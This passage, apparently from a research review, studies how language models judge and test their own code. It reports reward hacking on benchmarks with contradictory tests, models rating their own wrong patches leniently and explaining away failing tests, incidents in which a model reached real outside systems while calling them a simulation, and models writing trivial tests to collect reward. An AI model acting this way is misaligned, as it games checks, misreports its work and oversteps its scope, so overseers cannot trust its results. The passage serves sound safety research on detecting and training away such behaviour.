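| In the same reply | 0.89 | 11 |

Most of the damage came from wrong patches, whose ratings rose more than those of correct ones. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about whether the judge was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.)

Shared misunderstanding can't explain the difference between the rows. If the model had misread the issue, it would have overrated its patch in a fresh context too, but in that context it could tell almost perfectly which patches were wrong.

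Pride in authorship doesn't fit the evidence well either. In a related experiment, Khullar and colleagues had models rate insecure patches in a fresh context, telling them that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10. A proud author should become defensive when told the work is theirs, though a model may not believe what it is told.

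The simplest alternative explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with the text before them. When a session already contains a patch offered as a solution, a favourable rating follows more naturally than an admission that the patch is wrong. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found a strong tendency of this kind in three small models answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggested an answer by attributing it to an expert, putting it in a formatting tag, or inserting it as the model's own earlier reply. The inserted reply changed the models' answers most often, although the models had never chosen it. The comparison is a little unfair, because after the inserted reply the user asked the model to explain its reasoning, which could sound like a request to defend the earlier answer.

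Consistency alone doesn't explain Khullar and colleagues' results, though. When they inserted another model's patch as the judge's own earlier reply, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The judge was lenient only when it had written the patch itself and the patch appeared as its earlier reply. Perhaps models recognise text they would have written, and are more consistent with it than with text that is only labelled as theirs.

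The ratings had no consequences for the model in any of these experiments, so the results don't meet the working definition of motivated behaviour. To test for a motive, researchers could keep everything in one session and vary only what happens to a patch with a low rating.

Whatever causes the leniency, a model that overrates its patch may treat a failing test as wrong. Longer reasoning probably won't prevent this. Khullar and colleagues varied how much one model could reason before judging the security of its code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

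### Tests that contradict the requirement

When a model's code and tests agree on a wrong answer, an observer usually can't tell whether the model misunderstood the requirement or departed from it to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two cases by giving models tests that contradict the stated requirement. A model that follows the requirement fails these tests, so any model that passes has departed from it.

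In one version of the benchmark, the researchers change a single expected result. For the price function, they might say that [3, 7, 12] should return 1 when the request implies 2. A model that took "at most 7" to mean "below 7" would pass this test in good faith. But most of the changes don't match a natural misreading. One of the benchmark's examples raises a count from 2 to 3.

The other version leaves less room for a model to pass in good faith. It keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the code must return both 2 and 1 for the same list. No reading of the requirement allows that, so a model can pass only by doing something other than solving the task.

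Models had instructions to put the requirement first, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 still passed the tests 54% of the time on contradictory versions of real software issues. With a single altered result, it passed 76% of the time on real issues and 2.9% of the time on short programming problems.

*ALEval* gives more recent rates for six models from 2026. It uses 103 of the short problems with contradictory tests and allows up to five attempts at each. After a model passed, it was asked, "Have you reward hacked? Answer yes or no." Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

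| Model | Passed, out of 103 | Answered yes when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 95 of 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 83 of 83 |
| GLM 5.1 | 78 | 77 of 78 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 | 2 of 2 |

The three models that passed most often admitted it in all but one case. The bottom three rows contain too few cases to support any conclusion about honesty.

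These admissions are hard to reconcile with a sincere misreading, because the misreader in the price example would say that the function did exactly what the shop wanted. But the question is leading, and ALEval put it only to models that had passed an impossible task. If models also say yes after solving ordinary problems, we learn little from the answer. A later admission also doesn't prove that the model recognised the departure while writing the code.

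ALEval interprets the models as confused about the task, with no bad intent. Zhong and colleagues' results lend this some support. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest ones. The loosest instructions asked models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that satisfied the tests may have guessed that the user cared about them more.

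Confusion explains less on larger tasks. For the software issues, changing from looser to strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Even on the short problems, o3 still passed a third of the time under the strictest wording. Instructions can fail in other settings too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from the evaluation organisation METR for a task on which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not reward hack" reduced the rate to 70%, while asking for only the methods that the designer probably intended raised it to 95%.

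Changing the consequences of failure comes closer to the working definition. Zhong and colleagues let models end a software task by asking for human help. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The requirement and the tests hadn't changed, but the models no longer had to keep failing. This is what we'd expect if pressure to pass had caused the behaviour.

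The exit also gave models fewer chances to go wrong, because asking for help ended the session. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since allowing repeated submissions had raised the average rate across all the models only from 33% to 38%.

Someone else wrote the tests in all these experiments, so the results don't show that models write weak tests for their own code. They do show that some models will violate a requirement they could have followed if they have to in order to pass. It isn't clear whether this gets worse as models improve. Rogero describes three comparisons. In two of them, more capable models generally did this more often, though one developer's models were an exception in each. In the third, more capable models did it less often.

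### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Kunda's motivated reasoners build a case for the conclusion they want. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning that looks much the same. In experiments that did not involve coding, they trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to comply with harmful requests or to prefer one kind of option, such as safe choices over risky ones or later payments over immediate ones. They then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite.

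As training went on, the models followed the principles less and more often twisted them in their reasoning to support the trained choice. Another model scored how genuine the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's.

A copy of the model rewarded for safe choices argued that principles favouring risk supported caution, and a copy rewarded for risky choices did the reverse, so the effect can't be explained by one answer being easier to defend. But most of the prompts asked the model to say which answer it thought was right before it considered the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, the reasoning usually still became more motivated, but less steadily.

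The written reasoning also misled a small model acting as a checker. The model caught some violations when it saw only the final answer, but approved the same answers after reading the reasoning. A more capable checker made this mistake on at most two of 60 examples. Something similar could happen when a model explains why a failing test doesn't matter, so a reviewer would be wise to look at the test and the requirement before reading the explanation.

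### What Anthropic means by "biased reasoning"

Anthropic has looked for this sort of reasoning in its own models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which misconfigured cybersecurity exercises let Claude models reach real outside systems. Anthropic calls it "biased reasoning" when models "selectively interpret evidence in ways that favor justifying their actions".

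In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly described the system as real for only 1% of its actions.

This resembles the gap between fresh and same-session ratings, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The exercise's instructions told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but the separate copies didn't have that information. Even an unbiased reader who trusted the instructions would have interpreted ambiguous evidence differently from the copies. The copies were also asked directly whether the evidence was real, unlike the original model.

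Some of Anthropic's other experiments changed the situation without changing that evidence. In one, an internal research model's target had gone offline. Anthropic reran the episode with an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible and the model gave a valid reason. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. As with GPT-5's option to ask for help, the model acted differently when failure carried no penalty, though the instruction also suggested that the environment might be broken.

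Another experiment supports the rival explanation, that models stay consistent with earlier text. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the task's scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning. The stake was the same in both conditions, so a wish to finish can't explain the difference.

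Milder biased reasoning also appears during reinforcement learning. Anthropic used a model to flag training episodes in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The table lists the most common forms in the training of Mythos 5.

| Anthropic's label | What the model does | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests won't check this" | Breaks a rule because the grading doesn't cover it | 42.1% |
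| "Manufactured excuse to give up" | Declares a task impossible after reconsidering it | 18.6% |
| "Answer-key guessing" | Gives an answer it thinks is wrong because the key probably has it | 15.5% |
| "Finding a loophole" | Follows the letter of a rule but not its purpose | 12.7% |
| "Explaining away failures" | Dismisses a failing test that it can't explain | 10.5% |

Myers or Kaner would recognize several of these behaviors. A model that relies on a gap in the tests knows about the problem, like the avoider. A model that explains away a failure weakens follow-up. Answer-key guessing is nearly the opposite of a shared misunderstanding, because the model gives an answer it believes is wrong.

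These episodes are uncommon. Anthropic's classifier flagged between about 2% and 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage, so "the tests won't check this" appeared in roughly one episode in a hundred. The flagged share did not rise over training in any of the five models Anthropic compared, which it takes as a sign that its training doesn't directly encourage the behaviour. But the classifier can find only reasoning that the model writes down, so it would miss a model that silently avoids an awkward case.

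Anthropic reports in its August 2026 study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, that reward hacking and reward-seeking learned in deliberately flawed training environments can generalise to serious misalignment. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, and in a simulated attack scenario it attacked an outside organisation in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so.

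Training can also reduce this bias. Anthropic made some tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### Reward-seeking or habit

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a model rewarded for passing tests does not necessarily come to want the reward. In reinforcement learning, reward makes some behaviour more likely, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". An agent rewarded for putting away trash learns to recognise trash, look for it and put it away, and it can do this without valuing the reward.

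A coding model could learn to test badly in the same way. If training rewards it when its tests pass, it may get into the habit of trying only ordinary lists of prices. It would then leave out the 7 even when nobody is grading the work and a failure would have no consequences for it.

Watching the model during training won't reveal which has happened. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that reinforcement learning favours the behaviour of both a model that pursues reward and a model with a suitable set of habits. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

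Researchers can separate them by changing what the model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The documents for the first copy said that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative. The second copy was trained on the reverse. The styles were neutral, such as two ways of writing the same loop in Python.

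The opposing authority is there because a model might otherwise assume that users share the grader's taste, and adopt the style to please them. The measure of reward-seeking is:

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

If the copies used the style in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The gap would be about 0 if the model used the style out of habit, regardless of either authority, and negative if the model sided with the other authority.

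Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded. In one evaluation, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task, and its belief about the grader affected whether it kept the promise.

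As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Its average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

This is the best match for the working definition, because the task stays the same and only the belief about what earns reward changes. It is also evidence that habits don't fully explain the behavior, at least for that training run. It doesn't fully refute the objection, since a model may follow the grader as a means to something else, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately leaves open. They also point out that a model can reward hack purely from habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests.

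A model that writes weak tests in pursuit of reward should write more demanding ones if it believes that graders reward finding faults. It may also go back to weak ones when it believes that nobody is checking. A model that writes weak tests out of habit won't respond much to either belief, and its developer would have to train the habit away. Such a model resembles the interns in Engel and Glöckner's mock trial, who kept favouring their side after they had stopped arguing for it.

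A habit also complicates the working definition. If researchers vary only what the prompt says about the stake, a model that learned from past rewards to always leave out the 7 will look unmotivated. They would also need to vary the reward during training. They could train two copies of a model on the same programs and requirements, rewarding one when its tests pass and the other when its tests expose faults. Both copies would then write tests for new faulty programs, from prompts that don't mention reward. If the copy rewarded for passes triggered fewer faults, the reward would be the cause, whether it had produced a goal or a habit.

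Højmark and colleagues' method could then help to tell whether the model is following the grader or a habit. Researchers would train two versions of the copy rewarded for passes. One would be trained on documents saying that graders now reward finding faults and users want tests to pass, and the other on documents saying that graders reward passing tests and users want faults found. If the version that believes graders reward finding faults starts including lists with a 7 and the other doesn't, the model is following the grader. If both still leave out the 7, habit is the more likely explanation.

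## What does the reward favour when a model writes its own tests?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write weak tests whether it gives the model a goal or only a habit. We can predict which tests will become more common by working out how much reward each kind earns. Suppose a model's code is correct 60% of the time, and its tests never fail correct code unless the model has misread the requirement.

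### Rewarding a model for passing its own tests

In the simplest setup, the model writes a program and some tests, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60% of its programs are correct and the tests catch half of the faulty ones. All the correct programs pass, and so do half of the other 40%, so the average reward is 0.8.

The model can get a higher reward by writing trivial tests, such as one that checks only that the output is a number. Every program then passes, and the average reward rises to 1.0.

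The average is also 1.0 if every faulty program comes from the same misreading as its tests, because the code then always passes them.

Four attempts at the price function show what training does with these rewards. The last column uses the GRPO formula from earlier.

| Comparison in the code | The model's own test | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` (right) | [3, 7, 12] should give 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
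| `<` (wrong) | [3, 7, 12] should give 2 | 0 | −1.73 |
| `<` (wrong) | The output should be a number | 1 | +0.58 |
| `<` (wrong) | [3, 7, 12] should give 1 | 1 | +0.58 |

Training discourages only the attempt whose test found the fault. The trivial test and the misread test get the same advantage, so the update favours both equally. The good test appears in two attempts, whose advantages add up to −1.15.

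This group still pushes the code slightly towards `<=`, because the advantages of the three attempts with `<` add up to −0.58. But that push depends on the good test. If p is the chance that the code is right and d is the share of faulty programs that the tests catch, then:

average reward = 1 − (1 − p)d

The model can raise its reward by writing better code or weaker tests. Starting from p = 0.6 and d = 0.5, raising p by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the reward, and lowering d by 0.1 adds 0.04. The gains are similar, but a weaker test is much easier to write than a better program. Once d reaches zero, improving the code no longer raises the reward.

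*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how quickly models find this sort of shortcut. The researchers did 325 training runs with small Qwen3 models on LeetCode programming problems, leaving loopholes in the grading. One loophole gave full reward if the model's own test function passed, even when the code failed the reference tests (the trusted tests that come with a problem). They recorded the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited the loophole.

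The arithmetic predicts the direction of the change but not its speed. Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploited the loophole more often at the start could take longer to reach the halfway point. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts per problem or saw easy problems before hard ones. With a better ordering of the same problems, the researchers could train for almost twice as long before exploitation took over.

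### Letting hidden tests grade the final code

In another setup, the model writes code, tests it, fixes any faults it finds and submits the result. The reward depends on whether the code passes hidden tests, and the model earns nothing for passing its own.

Suppose again that the model's tests catch half of its faulty programs, and that it successfully repairs 70% of the faults they catch. The tests catch faults in 20% of all programs and the model repairs 14%, so its success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.74. With r for the share of caught faults that the model repairs:

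success rate = p + (1 − p)dr

Trivial tests catch nothing and leave the success rate at 0.60, so this reward favours discriminating tests.

| The model's tests | Average reward for passing its own tests | Average reward from hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Catch half of the faulty programs | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Trivial | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Share the misreading behind every faulty program | 1.00 | 0.60 |

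The bottom row shows the limit of this approach. Even when the reward favours careful testing, a model that has misread the requirement writes tests that agree with its code. If half of the faulty programs contain slips and half contain misreadings, fixing every slip raises the success rate to only 0.80. The hidden tests penalise programs based on misreadings, but only after the model has submitted them.

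The advantage of discriminating tests also shrinks if some of their expected results are wrong, because the model may then break correct code while trying to repair it. In this example, the tests do more harm than good if they lead the model to break more than 23% of its correct programs (0.14 ÷ 0.60). It would be hard to stay below that limit with some real test suites. At the rejection rates given earlier for Fable 5 (44% for correct programs and 13% for wrong ones), the model would gain less than 4 percentage points from repairs, and would lose that entire gain if it broke about one in seven of the correct programs that its tests rejected.

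Rewarding a model for passing hidden tests also does little to teach it to write good tests. Even in the favourable case, better tests change the result of only 14 attempts in 100. In the rest, either the code was right from the start or the model failed to find or fix the fault, so good and bad tests earn the same reward. Researchers have therefore tried to reward the tests directly.

### Rewarding tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

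The obvious way to reward a test directly is to run it against a reference solution and give the reward if the solution passes. This penalises wrong expected results, but a trivial test still gets the full reward.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this reward only at first. Once about 75% of the model's tests agreed with the reference solution, they switched to rewarding only tests that the reference solution passed and a particular wrong program failed. Training with the first reward alone made the tests only modestly better at picking out good programs. Starting with the second didn't work either, because a small model almost never wrote a test that received it.

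*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that combines the two requirements in one formula. CURE starts from a common use of generated tests, in which a model writes several programs for the same problem, runs them all against a set of generated tests, and submits the one that passes the most. This works if correct programs tend to pass more tests than wrong ones.

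To derive the formula, take one correct program, one wrong program and one generated test. Call the test right if its expected result is right. The formula uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that the test is right.
- p₀₁ is the chance that the wrong program passes a right test.
- p₀₀ is the chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

The correct program always passes a right test and always fails a wrong one. It therefore gains a point on the wrong program when the test is right and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p₀₁). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p₀₀. Otherwise they tie. The correct program's expected lead per test is:

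μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

If μ is positive and the tests are independent, the correct program's chance of finishing ahead after m tests is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as m grows. This bound is weak when there are few tests, and with μ = 0.5 and 16 tests it is only 39%. If μ is negative, the wrong program will almost certainly finish ahead given enough tests.

For trivial tests, p_u and p₀₁ are both 1, so μ is 0 and the tests can't separate the programs. A shared misreading raises p₀₀. Suppose every test includes a 7 and the wrong program leaves it out. It fails every correct test but passes every test that shares its misreading, so μ = p_u − (1 − p_u). If 60% of the tests contain the misreading, μ is −0.2, and adding more tests makes the wrong program more likely to win. A high average μ across many problems doesn't help with a problem that the model usually misreads.

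During training, CURE estimates μ for each generated test by running it on all the programs the model wrote for the problem. A program counts as correct if it passes every reference test. If all the correct programs pass the generated test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. Otherwise, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the model writes ten programs for the shop, of which six are right and four leave out the 7.

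| Generated test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 7, 12] should give 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | +4 |
| The output should be a number | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| [3, 7, 12] should give 1 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | −4 |

Unlike a reward for passing one's own tests, CURE's reward distinguishes trivial tests from tests based on a misreading. It can do this only because the reference tests have already identified the six correct programs. If no reference test included a 7, all ten programs would count as correct and all three generated tests would earn 0.

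The CURE team compared this reward with a simpler one that gives 1 if all the correct programs pass the test. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. With CURE's reward, these figures fell moderately, to 36.5% and 9.1%.

Training with CURE improved the tests much more than the code. Averaged over two models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3.

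### Rewarding information about correctness

*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse". Its method, CoVer, also runs each generated test on a set of programs, but scores each program by the share of reference tests it passes. This helps early in training, when hardly any program passes every reference test and an all-or-nothing score would give almost all of them the same failing mark.

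CoVer rewards a test for its mutual information with these scores, which measures how much you learn about a program's score by finding out whether it passed the test:

I = Σ P(e, v) log [P(e, v) ÷ (P(e)P(v))]

Here e is the result of the generated test (pass or fail), v is the program's score on the reference tests, and the sum covers every combination of the two. If all programs pass the generated test, you learn nothing and the reward is zero.

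One training problem was to count the sequences of a given length whose product is a given number. The model wrote 16 programs, half of them correct. All 16 passed a test with length 1 and product 1, so that test received no reward. Another test used length 3 and product 12. All eight correct programs and one wrong program passed it, and it received a reward of 0.685, the highest possible for a test that nine of the 16 programs pass.

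However, mutual information can be as high for a wrong test as for a right one. With the ten price programs, the test that expects 2 for [3, 7, 12] passes the six right programs and fails the four wrong ones, while the misreader's test does the reverse. If the wrong programs all have the same reference score, both tests have mutual information of 0.67, because each separates the two groups perfectly. CoVer therefore gives a reward only if programs with higher scores tend to pass the test, meaning that the covariance between passing and the score is positive. The misreader's test fails this check and gets a reward of 0. The reference tests again determine which of the two opposite answers is right.

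Replacing CoVer's reward with a simpler one lowered the average success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model's code from 35.9% to 33.9%. Training without a tester gave 33.5%, so a tester with the simpler reward added only 0.4 percentage points. It is unclear exactly what the simpler reward was. The main text uses the reference to define it as 1 if all correct programs pass the test, but an appendix defines it as the share of all programs that pass, without using the reference.

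CoVer also drops tests that duplicate each other's results, because a model tends to write many tests for the same typical inputs. In one example, one test checked the third term of a Fibonacci sequence and another checked the fourth, but the same two programs failed both. Removing such duplicates raised the average success rate by 1.7 points.

Of the programs that passed all 16 of the trained model's tests, 86.8% were correct. One incorrect program that passed was supposed to copy a list but instead gave the same list a second name. This bug appears only if the user copies a list, changes one version and then reads the other. The model hadn't misread anything and its tests weren't trivial, but none of them did all three steps.

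### Paying a separate tester when the code fails

CURE and CoVer train one model to write both code and tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models with opposed rewards. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the tester gets a higher reward when they fail. The tester can read each program before writing tests, so it can target specific weaknesses.

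Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. The code model's reward is:

R_C = ½(pass rate on old tests + pass rate on new tests)

The tester's reward has two parts:

R_T = α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty

Validity is the share of its tests that run, aren't duplicates and have an expected result that matches the reference solution's output. Difficulty is ½(pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1), which is higher when the new tests are harder for the code than the old ones. If there are no old tests yet, the code model's reward is the pass rate on new tests, and difficulty is 1 minus that rate.

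When a tester writes a wrong expected result, the training process replaces it with the reference solution's answer and uses the corrected test to grade the code. The tester loses validity but can still earn credit for difficulty. The table shows what a tester would earn for a single test of the faulty price function, with no old tests. (In the experiment, the tester wrote five tests at a time.)

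| The tester's test | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 7, 12] should give 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 7, 12] should give 1, which the reference corrects to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [2, 6] should give 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The reward gives the tester no incentive to work out the right answer when α is 0, or to choose a difficult input when α is 1. Only the middle setting gives the highest reward to a test that combines a difficult input with the right answer.

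The results fit this pattern. Code-A1 scored testers by multiplying the percentage of valid tests by the percentage of deliberately altered programs that the tests detected. The smallest tester scored 7.14 with α at 0.5 but 3.94 with α at 0, where its training was unstable. With α at 1, it ended up writing trivial tests, which gave the code model high rewards without teaching it much.

With the middle setting, Code-A1 did slightly better than training on a fixed set of reference tests. The table gives average success rates on three coding benchmarks. In the self-play version, one model wrote both the code and the tests.

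| Size of model | Fixed reference tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 beats the fixed tests by 0.35 to 1.01 points. Much of this could be luck, since two CoVer runs with identical settings differed by as much as 0.61 points on CoVer's own benchmarks. Code-A1 calls the fixed tests human-annotated, but the training problems come from KodCode, which the KodCode paper describes as synthetic. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about tests that people wrote.

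The contest between the two models may also matter less than the tests it produces. A new code model trained on a fixed set of tests from the trained tester reached 56.75%, almost as high as Code-A1's 56.95%.

The trained tester did learn to find specific bugs. In one problem, a program had to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum. A faulty program passed the reference tests and the untrained tester's tests, but could list the same set twice if the input contained many repeated numbers. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the fault.

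### Did Code-A1 observe collusion?

The main argument for using two models is that a single model would cheat if it could read its own code while writing tests. Code-A1 calls this "self-collusion" and says the model would write trivial tests to collect easy rewards. But the paper assumes this would happen and never trains a single model under those conditions to measure it. Its self-play model couldn't see its own code when it wrote tests, a restriction meant to prevent collusion.

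The experiments with the smallest model cover three of the four possible combinations.

| | Tester can't see the code | Tester sees the code |
|---|---|---|
| One model for both roles | 55.88% | Not tested |
| Separate models | 55.00% | 56.95% |

When the tester couldn't see the code, using separate models did slightly worse than using one. With separate models, letting the tester see the code added almost two points. The experiment therefore supports giving the tester access to the code, but doesn't show that the tester has to be a separate model. Finding out would require running the missing condition, in which a single model writes both the code and the tests and can see the code while writing the tests.

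A shared model might not collude under these rewards. GRPO normally compares tests only with other tests for the same problem, using the tester's reward, and easy tests do badly in that comparison. A model would write easy tests if it maximised the sum of the two roles' rewards. With α at 0.5 and no old tests, that sum is 0.5 plus half the pass rate plus half the validity, and easy tests raise it.

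Shared training can still cause trouble less directly. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. They warn that if both programs in a pair are wrong, the model may start writing empty programs, because these are easy to judge correctly. They prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. This is close to the collusion that the Code-A1 team fear, but Singh and colleagues give no figures for how often it happened.

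SimHack provides stronger evidence that models exploit rewards for passing their own tests. But its loophole rewarded the model directly for passing, while Code-A1 rewards the tester when the code fails.

### What the reference adds

All three methods rely on something outside the model to determine what is correct. CURE and CoVer need reference tests, and Code-A1 needs a reference solution. The CURE paper correctly describes its method as working without "ground-truth code", but the method still uses reference tests to determine which programs are right.

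Opposed rewards can't replace a reference solution. Suppose Code-A1 had none and rewarded the tester whenever the code failed. The tester could claim that [3, 7, 12] should give 5, and every sensible program would fail. Rewarding failure removes the incentive to go easy on the code, as would using an outsider who is pleased to find bugs, but the tester could still misread "at most 7". The reference solution supplies the correct reading if whoever wrote it understood the request.

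Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, tried to use agreement instead of a reference. Their model writes several programs and several tests, then runs every program on every test. It treats a group of programs and tests that agree with each other as probably correct, and rewards programs for belonging to the group and tests for passing a program from it.

Fan and colleagues point out that a test could earn this reward by asserting only that true is true. They therefore make small changes, known as mutations, to the chosen program and give a test extra reward for each altered version that fails it. Trivial tests get no extra reward because they detect none of the changes.

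This can work well when the model is usually right. Without any reference answers, ZeroCoder improved one 7-billion-parameter model's code generation by 14.5% relative to its starting level. The fixed rules for choosing the agreeing group became less reliable as the model changed, a problem the researchers call "selector drift". Readjusting the rule during training, using ten problems with known answers, raised the improvement to 21.6%.

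But the extra reward can make a shared misreading worse. Suppose most of the model's programs and tests leave out the 7, so the chosen program contains `p < 7`. This program passes the misreader's test, which expects 1 for [3, 7, 12], so the test earns the basic reward. A common mutation changes `<` to `<=`, which here produces the correct program. The correct program fails the misreader's test, so the test earns extra reward for detecting the change.

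## Can training remove a misreading that the model's code and tests share?

Many self-training methods have no reference solution that could expose a misreading. The model makes up its own tasks, gets an answer key, and trains on its solutions that match the key. To find out which errors this training can correct, Chauhan and colleagues taught a small model two misreadings and then let it train on its own tasks.

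The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion parameters. One misreading, from the price example, is taking "at most n" to mean "below n". The other is counting positions from zero, so "the 2nd smallest" of [3, 7, 12] comes out as 12 instead of 7.

Chauhan and colleagues planted both misreadings by fine-tuning (further training) a model on worked answers that stated the misreading and programs that implemented it. Strong planting used 500 examples of each kind per misreading, and weak planting used 100. On test questions about "at most", the model gave the misread answer 92% of the time after strong planting and 75% after weak planting. It misread "the k-th smallest" at least 99% of the time in both cases.

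Each round of self-training starts with 3,000 requests for tasks. For each task that tests a specification, the model writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and a call that runs the program on one input. The model then tries eight times to predict the call's output, seeing the specification but not the program. If between one and seven attempts match the answer key, up to two of the matching solutions go into the training data. The newly trained model writes the tasks for the next round.

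### Three conditions for a direct correction

Suppose that in one task the model writes "count the prices that are at most 7" and calls its program on [3, 7, 12]. The task can correct the misreading directly only if three conditions hold.

The misreading must change the answer to the task. It does here, because the correct reading gives 2 and the misreading gives 1. With the list [3, 12], both readings would give 1.

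Training can remove the misreading only if the answer key contradicts it. The model's program contains `p < 7`, so running it gives a key of 1, and the loop would train on misread solutions. A program with `p <= 7` gives a key of 2, which contradicts the misreading.

The model must also produce the correct answer in at least one of its attempts. If the answer key is 2 and one of eight attempts gives 2, that solution goes into the training data. If all eight give 1, the task adds nothing to the training data, even though its key is right.

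A task on which the misreading matters is like a test input that triggers a fault, and an answer key that contradicts the misreading is like a correct expected result. The remaining condition has no equivalent in ordinary testing, because a programmer can learn from a failing test whose expected result surprises them, while in this loop the model learns only by imitating its own attempts.

If each attempt independently gives the keyed answer with probability q, the loop keeps the task with probability:

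1 − (1 − q)⁸ − q⁸

This is 99% when q is 50%, 22% when q is 3%, and under 1% when q is 0.1%. The strongly planted model answered about 3% of the "at most" test questions correctly. But when Chauhan and colleagues used mostly correct keys, only 9 of the model's 461 "at most" tasks passed the filter in the first round, perhaps because the rare right answers were concentrated on a few tasks.

Reinforcement learning has a similar restriction, because GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all attempts earn the same reward. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, therefore distinguish wrong labels a model can produce from those it can't. An answer key of 500 for [3, 7, 12] would mostly waste the task. A key of 1 does more harm, because the model readily gives that answer and training rewards it.

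Training on other tasks can also change errors indirectly. When Yang and colleagues gave wrong labels to half of a set of maths problems, the model's accuracy on those problems at first rose along with its accuracy on the rest. So a task that fails one of the three conditions can't directly correct the misreading, but training on other tasks may still weaken it.

### Why running the code doesn't settle the question

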